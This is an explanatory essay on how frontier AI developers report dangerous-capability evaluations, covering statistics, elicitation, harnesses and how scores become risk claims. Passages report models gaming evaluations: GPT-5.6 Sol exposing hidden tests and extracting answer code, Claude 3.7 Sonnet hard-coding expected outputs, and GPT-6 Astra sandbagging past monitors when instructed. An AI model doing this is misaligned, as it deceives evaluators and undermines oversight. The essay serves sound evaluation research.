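# How much frontier AI developers should publish about their evaluations and how they interpret the results

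## What a model report contains

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. They then publish a report on the tests and why they think the model is safe enough to release. Researchers and companies disagree about how much these reports should disclose. A developer can publish only a score, or it can also explain how it ran the test, why it interprets the score as it does and what it did in response. Each addition takes staff time, and some of the information could help a competitor or an attacker.

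### Tests and thresholds

A model's abilities come from training and nobody writes them in by hand, so developers have to test the model to find out what it can do. A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could help cause serious harm. Developers use four main kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which developers can reuse across models. An agent task gives the model a goal and some tools and measures how far it gets on its own. In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely, looking for dangerous help it will give or ways around its safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search, often with random assignment, and takes the difference between the groups as the model's contribution.

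Benchmarks are common in published reports. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for example, has sections on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, which both concern laboratory procedure. Reports can also describe agent tasks. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, in simulation, and then design checks on its own findings. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that Anthropic ran a controlled trial for its Claude 4 report on whether AI assistance helps people acquire and plan biological weapons.

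A test result obliges a company to act only if the company has said in advance how it will respond. Companies do this in a *safety framework*, a published policy on which capabilities require stronger safeguards and how the developer tests for them. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which those safeguards are required. To set one, a company works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and describes the ability the model would need to do so. It then picks tests relevant to that ability, runs them on each new model and compares the results with the threshold. If a model has reached the threshold, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

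Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it can give meaningful help to novices (people with a basic technical background) in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. The framework calls for safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that also tests models, collects such passages from twelve published frameworks and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. Two companies, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark numbers, while most of the others describe their thresholds in words.

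Applying a threshold defined in words takes judgement. OpenAI's High threshold concerns what a novice could do in the real world with a model's help, which no set of exam questions measures directly. Someone at the company has to decide whether the scores mean the model has reached the threshold, and outsiders can check that decision only as far as the company discloses its reasoning.

### From the model card to the 200-page report

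Outsiders look to the *model report*, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. Companies call it a system card or a model card. The term "model card" comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who in 2019 proposed a standard format for the basic facts about a new model, including its performance and risks. Testing for dangerous capabilities was added in 2023, when leading companies made voluntary commitments to the White House and, in September, the first safety framework appeared. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own frameworks, and four more joined later. The reports then grew long. The Claude Opus 4.5 report of November 2025 had 150 pages, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025), and the Claude Opus 4.8 report six months later had 244, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction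 on the Table* (2026).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a fairly typical model report. It was published on 1 September 2026 and has at least 210 pages. Fable and Mythos are two configurations of one model. Fable is open to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted organisations can use Mythos with looser restrictions. (Anthropic has since released version 5.2 of both, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).) The evaluations cover seven areas. The longest section, at nearly 50 pages, is on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. About 30 pages deal with the thresholds of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and another 14 with cyber capabilities. The rest covers the model's handling of harmful requests,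 its safety when it acts as an agent, its possible welfare, and its usefulness in coding, science and office work.

Chemical and biological tests, the kind most often at issue on this subject, fill 16 pages. Anthropic first explains what it measured, then reports tests that people ran with the model, automated tests grouped by the threshold they relate to, and its conclusions. It judges that the model has reached CB-1, the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons, though it holds this view "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had already used for Fable 5.

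Other companies arrange the same material differently. The chapter on OpenAI's thresholds starts on page 71 of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), after chapters on health advice, hallucinations and alignment. By November OpenAI had moved it forward. Turner found the biological tests on pages 7 to 22 of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), whose headings separate tests for the High threshold from tests for the Critical threshold and list the rest under "additional informational assessments". This small change has some value because readers can tell from the headings alone which tests OpenAI counts towards a threshold.

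### Four layers

Page counts say little about what a reader can check. It helps to separate four layers that a developer can disclose or withhold:

- the **result**, meaning the raw results before anyone draws a conclusion from them: scores, numbers of runs, outcomes per task, and transcripts of what the model wrote;
- the **method**, or how the developer built, ran and graded the test;
- the **interpretation**, the reasoning that leads from the result to a claim about risk;
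- the **decision**, what the developer then did about release and safeguards.

One sentence in the summary of Anthropic's September card shows why reports need to separate results, method and interpretation. The result was that the model's score on a test of running a covert influence campaign fell within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The method was to test a "helpful-only" variant, a version without safeguards. Anthropic interpreted the outcome as inconclusive because the test appears saturated (scores are too close to the ceiling to tell models apart) and because the campaign's targets were simulated people. A reader who saw only the score would have concluded that the model was in the range of the Tier 2 threshold.

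OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra is a clear example of the decision layer. It says that the model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It then lists measures OpenAI took in response, including stricter isolation of the model inside the company.

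The rest of this discussion uses a simpler, invented example. A developer tests a new model by describing 100 laboratory experiments that went wrong and asking how to fix each one. The model answers 83 of the questions correctly, and the developer publishes only that figure in its report.

| Layer | What a reader of "83 of 100" still does not know |
|---|---|
| Result | Whether 83 comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs; how much chance could have moved it; which 17 questions the model missed; what the previous model scored |
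| Method | Who wrote the questions; whether the model chose from a list or composed its own answers; who graded them; whether the safeguards were on; how hard the developer tried to bring out the model's best performance; whether the questions had been in the training data |
| Interpretation | What a working virologist would score; which score would have reassured the developer and which would have alarmed it; how far skill at troubleshooting carries over to making a weapon; what the other tests showed |
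| Decision | Whether the developer treated its biological threshold as reached; which safeguards it added; who approved the release, and whether anyone inside the company objected |

The meaning of the 83 depends on where the questions came from, how the model had to answer them, and how well people do on the same test. The score is a reason for alarm if practising virologists wrote the questions, other virologists get 40 of them right, and the model had to compose its own answers. It is almost no evidence about weapons if the questions came from a public textbook, each had four options, and biology students get 90.

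### Full on one layer, silent on another

Real reports have gaps of this kind, but not all the same ones. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM checklist. All three companies had used a version of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals (ranges that show how far chance could have moved the score) but no scores for human experts. OpenAI's report on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 gave the expert scores but no confidence intervals.

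Anyone reading about Gemini could therefore see that it beat earlier Gemini models, and by roughly how much, but not whether that was worrying. Reed and colleagues compared its scores on six tests with expert scores already published elsewhere. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test. Even so, the expert scores help readers judge whether Gemini's results are evidence of danger.

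More recent reports contain far more results, and the complaint has shifted to how developers interpret them. In November 2026, Anthropic had teams with expert members work on demanding scientific scenarios with help from Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, quotes the findings. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but he objects that readers cannot tell what higher number would have changed the conclusion. The three reports from 2025 also lacked a concrete falsification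 condition, a result that would have led the developer to conclude otherwise.

Sometimes a reader has to assemble the interpretation from several documents. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic bases the CB-2 verdict largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. The new model differed only modestly from Mythos and still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos. Readers need the Mythos report to weigh those weaknesses. For the risk that the model might act against its developers' intentions, Anthropic refers readers to a separate risk report from August 2026. Relying on earlier documents avoids repetition and may be the only practical approach when new models arrive every few weeks, but an error in an earlier document would carry over into the later ones.

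Outside testers can publish part of what a company leaves out. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of OpenAI's model. SecureBio got access on 26 October, three weeks before release, including to an unreleased variant without biological safeguards. It also tested an early variant with only the external filters switched off, and found that the model rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The model had already refused them when the full production safeguards were on. The report lets readers follow a finding from the test to the change in the product. SecureBio published it on 2 December, fifteen days after the model went on sale.

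The companies' own promises leave most of this open. OpenAI has said that it will publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations, its reasoning for a deployment decision and any other decisive context. Anthropic has promised "key information" about evaluation and deployment, without sensitive details. McCaslin and colleagues quote both statements. Neither specifies how much of the method will be published, and each company decides for itself what counts as decisive, key or sensitive. The dispute is therefore over which of the four layers a developer should make public, in how much detail, and who, if anyone, should see the rest. Candidates include government institutes and outside evaluators such as SecureBio, which already see information that the public does not.

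## How a score was produced

In the invented example, a developer reports that its model fixed 83 of 100 failed experiments. That score depends on both the model and the developer's choices in writing, running and marking the test. In published tests, such choices have changed the same model's scores by tens of percentage points.

### Chance

The 100 questions are a sample of the problems that come up in a laboratory. Another 100, written by the same people to the same standard, might have given 79 or 88. For a share of correct answers, a common confidence interval is the Wilson interval:

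(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share correct (0.83), n is the number of questions (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.818 ± 0.073, or about 74% to 89%. With 1,000 questions and the same share correct, the range would shrink to about 81% to 85%.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), uses the same figures and adds a second model that gets 87 right. Its interval runs from 79% to 92%, so the two scores alone give little reason to think the second model is better. Results for each question would help. If the second model solved the same 83 questions and four more, that is fairly good evidence of progress. If it gained 19 and lost 15, the difference could easily be luck.

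Repeating a test removes only part of the uncertainty in its score. The US standards agency NIST summarises its guide AI 800-3 in *New Report* (2026). The guide distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. According to the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google ran each of its biology and chemistry benchmarks 100 times, with the answer options in a new order each time. This measures benchmark accuracy very precisely but does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Generalized accuracy matters for a claim about weapons, since nobody planning an attack will ask exactly the questions in the test. When NIST analysed 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST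 also tried a method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with the ability of each model. This method often gave narrower intervals but required more assumptions about the data.

Chance matters most when a score lies near a threshold. For its 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave the model 30 tries at a programming task that involved removing near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic had decided it would rule out the ability in question if the success rate was below a threshold of 20%. The model succeeded 4 times, or 13%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it. The 95% Wilson interval for that result is 5% to 30%, so the true rate could well have been above the threshold. Anthropic had stronger evidence from a set of 42 real software problems, on which the model averaged 23% against a threshold of 50%.

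Statistical corrections can also change a finding. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a 2024 article by Chan, describes OpenAI's trial of whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological attack. OpenAI split the task into five stages, applied a correction that requires stronger evidence from each test when several are run, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the stages belong to one task and that the effect was significant when he considered them together. Such corrections guard against false alarms, but in a safety test missing a danger may be the worse mistake, so readers need the results for each stage as well as the overall conclusion.

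### The form of the question

If the 100 questions in the example each have four options, a model that guesses at random will get about 25 right. A model that scores 83 may have worked out 77 answers and guessed another 6 correctly. If each question instead requires the model to mark four statements as true or false, with credit only when all four marks are correct, random guessing succeeds one time in 16.

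In its 2025 report on o3, OpenAI used a single-answer version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later ran both models on the version it recommends, which requires selecting every correct answer, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling that hid the improvement. OpenAI had used an early variant with slightly different questions, so format may not account for the whole change. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the single-answer format was easier, as it did in the same report for another test whose format it had changed.

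### The people in the comparison

Comparing a model's score with experts' scores is fair only if both took the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results looked far more impressive when Reed and colleagues compared them with expert scores. On the virology test, though, the comparison favors Gemini, because the experts had to find every correct answer while Gemini had to pick one. The experts would presumably have scored higher on Gemini's version.

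"Expert" can also mean several things. Anthropic collected expert scores for part of the virology test and found that the experts did well only in their own subfields. An average over all the questions is therefore lower than what a specialist would score on the questions that matter for a particular virus. To account for this, Anthropic set its threshold at expert-level performance across every subfield. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the ordinary human baseline, which is lower.

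ARC-AGI-3, which tests general ability rather than danger, has an even odder pair of human baselines. The model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives the human success rate as 100% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), meaning that people can solve every game. It tried the games on about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level, so people who gave up do not affect the median. Using ARC Prize's logs of the public games, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%. A developer could therefore present a score of 50% as half the human level or as slightly above the estimated average, depending on which baseline it publishes.

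### Elicitation

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, attempts and extra training a tester uses to bring out a model's best performance. A model that lacks a tool it needs, or gives up early, will fail at tasks it could do with better elicitation. A company has a strong incentive to avoid such failures on a product benchmark. Chan points out that in 2024 OpenAI let GPT-4o reason step by step on a general knowledge test and reported its score of 88.7% next to rivals' scores obtained without that technique. GPT-4o scored 87.2% without it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a company has the opposite incentive, because a low score permits release.

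Better elicitation can raise a score greatly. The starkest example in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* comes from cyber tests that Meta ran. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set of them rose from 5% to 100%. AI Lab Watch adds that Meta's model was not dangerous. Meta was still wrong to treat the low scores as proof of that.

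Agent tasks add another source of variation, the *harness*, which is the software that passes information between the model and the task and controls, among other things, what the model can remember. In July 2026 OpenAI found that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness had been substantially lowering GPT-5.6 Sol's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

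ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Most people quoted 62.7% and 99.9%, the best result from each column. These results differ in reasoning effort as well as harness, but the table shows that the harness matters far more. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. News outlets also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage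 made this comparison.

ARC Prize reasonably defends both scores. A common harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while a company's own harness shows what its customers can expect. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the higher score should carry more weight because an attacker can use whatever works best. A developer that reports only the common-harness score could understate the danger by a wide margin without saying anything false. None of the three reports from spring 2025 that Reed and colleagues examined gave full details of elicitation.

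### The number of attempts

A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, because the chance that it fails all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. In general, the chance of solving a task at least once in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on a single try. Testers call the share of tasks solved at least once in k tries *pass@k*.

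An average score is not enough to work out pass@k. Suppose a model averages 10% on a set of tasks. If it has a 10% chance of solving each task, ten tries raise the score to about 65%. If it always solves one task in ten and never solves the rest, ten tries still give 10%. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% both on questions about small tables and on questions about logical fallacies. However, the models answered each table question more consistently, and more of the variation in their table scores came from differences between questions. Extra attempts would therefore probably help more with the fallacy questions.

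A developer's published score can be consistent with a wide range of single-attempt success rates. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI models, noted that Astra scored 99.2% within four attempts on a test of reverse-engineering compiled software. If the attempts are independent, its average on a single attempt could be from about 70% to 99%. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved 4 of 13 medium cyber challenges, and gave the number of attempts as "between pass@5 and pass@30". A challenge that the model solves 5% of the time has a 23% chance of counting as solved with 5 attempts and a 79% chance with 30.

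The number of attempts a model is allowed can change its score considerably, as Google's results on RE-Bench show. RE-Bench is METR's set of seven research engineering tasks that take a human expert several hours, and it scores a model's work against a good human solution. Google used five of the tasks to test whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could speed up AI research. According to AI Lab Watch, Google first reported a score of about 0.15, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. Google's model card of 9 May 2025 gives 0.73 and includes a note that the company had recalculated the figure "using METR’s methodology", but the note does not give the number of attempts. Google did not change the surrounding text, so the same card puts Gemini at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance and mentions its "poor median performance". Both can be true, because a model's typical attempt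 may be poor while the best of several is good. Google concluded with either score that the model had not reached its threshold, so it is hard to tell how much the score affected that conclusion.

AI Lab Watch's second comparison on RE-Bench is harder to interpret. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four of the seven tasks and reported an average of 0.2386, which it called "well below human performance". It got 0.21 from the previous model. According to AI Lab Watch, METR had earlier got 0.51 from that previous model on the same tasks, more than twice what Anthropic got from either model. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but Anthropic had warned in its report that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. Google's correction suggests another explanation. If METR's 0.51 also rests on several attempts per task, some of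 the gap comes from the extra attempts and not from better prompting. Anthropic could have cleared this up with a sentence or two on how the two set-ups differed.

Whether a developer should allow many attempts depends on who would use the model and for what. A programmer can run ten versions of a script and keep the fastest. A novice with ten conflicting explanations of a failed experiment may have no way to tell which is right, so a single-attempt score is closer to real use for the laboratory questions in the example. AI Lab Watch quotes another reason Anthropic once gave for counting ten tries, which is that a model that passes 10% of the time can probably be improved without much trouble. This reason applies to the laboratory questions too, because the model may soon answer them reliably even if a user can't pick out the right answer today.

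### What counts as a success

A score also depends on how the answers are graded. When another AI model does the grading, it can repeatedly make the same mistake, and ISED recommends that people check a sample of its decisions. On agent tasks, the model being tested can also cheat.

METR (2026) encountered cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it used hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected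 answer.

METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. When it dropped the affected attempts, it lost all its data on several of the longest tasks and got an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

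Each of these rules can skew the score. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. If METR had followed its usual rule and published only "11.3 hours", readers would have taken it for an ordinary result, about level with Claude Opus 4.6.

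### With and without safeguards

Publicly released models refuse many dangerous requests. Suppose that in the example the model refused to answer 15 of the 100 questions and the developer marked the refusals as wrong. That means it answered 83 of the other 85 correctly. Its score reflects its willingness to answer as much as its knowledge, and someone who found a way around the refusals would have a much more capable assistant than the score implies.

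Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should therefore publish two sets of results. A *pre-mitigation result* comes from a version that refuses nothing, which companies often have to build specially. It estimates what an attacker could do after breaking the safeguards, retraining the model or stealing it. A *post-mitigation result* comes from the version with safeguards and shows whether they work. The appropriate response depends on both:

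| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What Bowen and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even as a download |
| No dangerous ability | Often complies | May be safe to release, but fix the safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous ability | Refuses reliably | Offer only through a controlled service, and protect the model from theft |
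| Dangerous ability | Often complies | Do not release without stronger safeguards |

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed company reports, only OpenAI's report on o1 gave both kinds of result in detail. Google reported on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards on. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without defining the term. Meta gave one sentence on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and said some models in its cyber tests had no guardrails, although they still refused requests. DeepSeek reported no safety tests. Outside evaluators mostly worked with the released versions, though by 2026 METR had a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and SecureBio had a similar version of a later OpenAI model.

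Bowen and colleagues illustrated their scheme with four older models. They could not access versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough that the released models almost never refused to answer. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter flagged as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% of the chemistry questions right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, and the other three models complied with 10–15%. The researchers set the limit for knowledge at 60%, which put GPT-4o in the worst category and o1 in the one that calls for a controlled service.

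These verdicts are fragile. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, call their limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance arbitrary, and with a knowledge limit of 80% none of the models counts as dangerous. The sample of requests is also small. A model that complies with 5 of 39 requests has a rate of 13% and a Wilson interval from 6% to 27%, which includes the 20% limit. GPT-4o's interval of roughly 35% to 65% does set it apart from the rest. The requests made no attempt to trick the model, so the results are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get. Chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal may also be a poor proxy for how much a model could help with weapons. The researchers did find that versions of Meta's Llama 3 retrained to refuse much less kept their chemistry scores, which gives the proxy some support.

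The case study is weak, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a refusal and a lack of ability produce the same low score and only a second measurement can separate them. Bowen and colleagues also consider the objection that one good reason for safety is enough, so there is no need to measure refusals in a model that cannot help with a weapon. They reply that the refusal rate shows whether the safeguards will be ready for the next, more capable model. This is a good reason for a company to run the test, but a weaker one for making it publish the result for a harmless model. Once a model has passed a threshold, the case for publishing both results is much stronger. The argument for release then depends entirely on the safeguards, and the pre-mitigation result shows how much risk they must contain and how near the model is to the next threshold. Another objection is that a version without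 safeguards is itself dangerous. Bowen and colleagues answer that companies can restrict access to it. Several companies already build such versions for testing, so publishing the results would add little to that risk.

A developer has to state the condition under which each number was produced, or readers can't properly compare them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it described a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" did so in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. It is unclear from OpenAI's sentence whether Astra's safeguards were also off. The meaning of 0% also depends on the number of runs. By the Wilson formula, no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and no failures in 1,000 runs with a rate of up to 0.4%.

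### Scores, outcomes and transcripts

A developer could describe all of these conditions in a paragraph for each test. Readers would have to trust the description unless the developer also gave them some of the underlying data, which can come in three levels of detail.

An outsider who has only a headline score can compute a rough interval if the developer gives the number of questions, and can look up human scores if someone has published them for the same version of the test. Reed and colleagues did this for Gemini. But the outsider can't tell whether the questions the model missed have anything in common. A score of 83% may be reassuring if the 17 missed questions all concern one step that every weapon requires, but not if they are scattered at random.

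Readers can answer that question if they have the outcome of each attempt at each task. They can also calculate pass@k for themselves, compare two models question by question, and find questions that every model is marked wrong on because the answer key is mistaken. METR has published run logs of this kind. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page uses them to build a table of 37 AI models and the seven tasks, with a 1 or a 0 for nearly every pair. Published logs can also help developers. OpenAI used ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate the average human score, which made its own model's 38.3% look much better by comparison.

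Readers need transcripts to see how GPT-5.6 Sol got its answers, which a table of ones and zeros would not have shown. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet includes excerpts from one transcript, in which the model had to speed up some training code. It legitimately made the code seven times faster, compared with four times for the human solution. It then broke some of the calculations and wrote the expected answers into the code so that the tests would pass. This final version was slower than the legitimate one. A grader that checked only whether the tests passed would have recorded a success, and one that used the final speed would have missed the model's best work. Transcripts also show whether a model refused, ran out of time or put a correct answer in the wrong format.

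Without transcripts, readers depend on the developer's own checks. Google looked at the best, median and worst attempts on RE-Bench, used AI to search for obvious cheating, and reported finding none. An outsider with the transcripts could repeat that search. But transcripts can't show how the model would have done with a better prompt, a different harness or no safeguards. Someone would have to run the model again to find out, and running a version without safeguards usually requires the developer's permission.

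## How a score becomes a claim about risk

To conclude from a score of 83 out of 100 that a model is safe to release, a developer has to make further claims about what the test represents and how much the score proves. Those claims can be wrong even when the score is accurate. Unless the developer explains those claims, a reader who had every transcript and could rerun every test would still not know why the developer considers the model safe to release.

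### The steps of the argument

Suppose the developer in the running example released an older model, which had fixed only 48 of the 100 failed experiments, without any biological safeguards. Written out in full, the argument for doing so would go something like this:

1. The model scored 48.
2. It could not have done much better with other prompts, tools or attempts.
3. A model that could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon would have scored at least 60.
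4. Therefore the model cannot guide a novice through making one.
5. The other tests, and what experts saw when they questioned the model, give no reason to think otherwise.
6. Therefore the model is safe to release without biological safeguards.

Only the first step is a measurement. The second depends on elicitation and on whether the model was trying. A model can do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. GPT-6 Astra managed to underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI got this result largely by telling the model to evade monitoring, so it isn't evidence that Astra sandbags of its own accord. But it does mean that a developer can't rule out sandbagging just because its monitors flagged nothing.

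The third step combines a claim about the test with a claim about a number. To judge either, readers need to know what kind of attack the developer has in mind. In a sample description by McCaslin and colleagues, a few people with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree are trying to make one of the biological agents that the US government controls most tightly. Specialised laboratory technique is a major obstacle for them. Questions about failed experiments are clearly relevant to that group, but much less relevant to a state laboratory that already employs virologists and wants to design a new pathogen.

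The argument fails at the third step because the new model scored 83. The developer might still have good reasons to release the model, such as strong safeguards, or evidence that novices can't turn good advice into working experiments. But that would be a different argument, and readers can't assess it unless the developer writes it down.

### Rule-out scores

A *rule-out score* is a score low enough to be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability tested. It works best when the test is easier than the dangerous task. Someone who can't swim across a pool can't swim the English Channel, but many people who can swim across a pool can't swim the Channel either.

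McCaslin and colleagues wrote a sample text in which an imaginary developer reports on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates score 60% on the test. The developer treats a model's score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. It treats a higher score as minor evidence of that skill and a reason for further testing. The developer registered the 60% threshold with an outside body before the test. It also admits that about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most weapon-makers probably wouldn't need.

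If the running example uses the same kind of test, the older model's 48 rules out the capability and the new model's 83 does not. Bayes' rule shows why the two results differ so much in strength. If C means that the model has the capability, then:

odds of C after the test = odds of C before × P(result | C) ÷ P(result | not C)

Suppose the developer starts with even odds that the model has C. A capable model would rarely fail such an easy test, say 2% of the time, while a model without the capability would fail 30% of the time. A score below 60 changes the odds to 0.02 ÷ 0.30, or 1 to 15, so the probability of C falls from 50% to about 6%. A score of 60 or more changes the odds to 0.98 ÷ 0.70, or 1.4 to 1, so the probability rises only to about 58%. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern holds for any test much easier than the dangerous task. To show that a model has a capability,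 a developer needs a *rule-in* score, which usually comes from a test about as hard as the dangerous task.

Scores vary by chance, so a score just below the cut-off is only weak evidence that the model's true ability is below it. If the cut-off is 60% on a test of 100 questions, a model must score 50% or lower for its whole 95% interval to lie below the cut-off. The developer should therefore state whether the cut-off applies to the score or to the upper end of the interval.

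The cut-off also depends on where the developer gets it. McCaslin and colleagues provide another sample text for cases where testing people isn't feasible. In it, eight biosecurity experts agree, over three rounds of discussion, that scores of 45–65% are moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. A score of 83% would be highly concerning by that standard. The two samples describe different tests, so they don't conflict, but a reader who sees only "83%" can't tell which standard is closer to the right one.

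### Falsification conditions

A rule-out score belongs to one test. A *falsification condition*, the stated result that would have led the developer to a different conclusion, belongs to the verdict on the model and may combine several tests. If the developer in the example decided that the new model had not reached its biological threshold, it could write:

> We would have treated the model as having reached the threshold if it had scored above 60 on this test and above the expert average on a test with written answers, or if novices with the model had completed a laboratory task significantly more often than novices without it.

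Readers could then see that the model has met the first half of one condition and look up the other results. Without such a statement, the developer could explain away almost any score. It could dismiss the 83 by saying that multiple-choice questions are unrealistic. If the model then did well on written answers, the developer could object that writing about an experiment is different from doing one. Either objection might be correct, but a developer that always finds one after seeing the result hasn't tested its conclusion.

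McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state whether they registered their conditions in advance and how much each test contributed to the verdict. In their sample text, the developer names a trial with novices as its primary evidence because the trial closely matched several critical steps of a real attack. A reader who disagrees with the verdict then knows which evidence to examine first. Reed and colleagues add that it is most important to specify which results would have led to a higher risk rating, because the dangerous error is to rate the risk too low.

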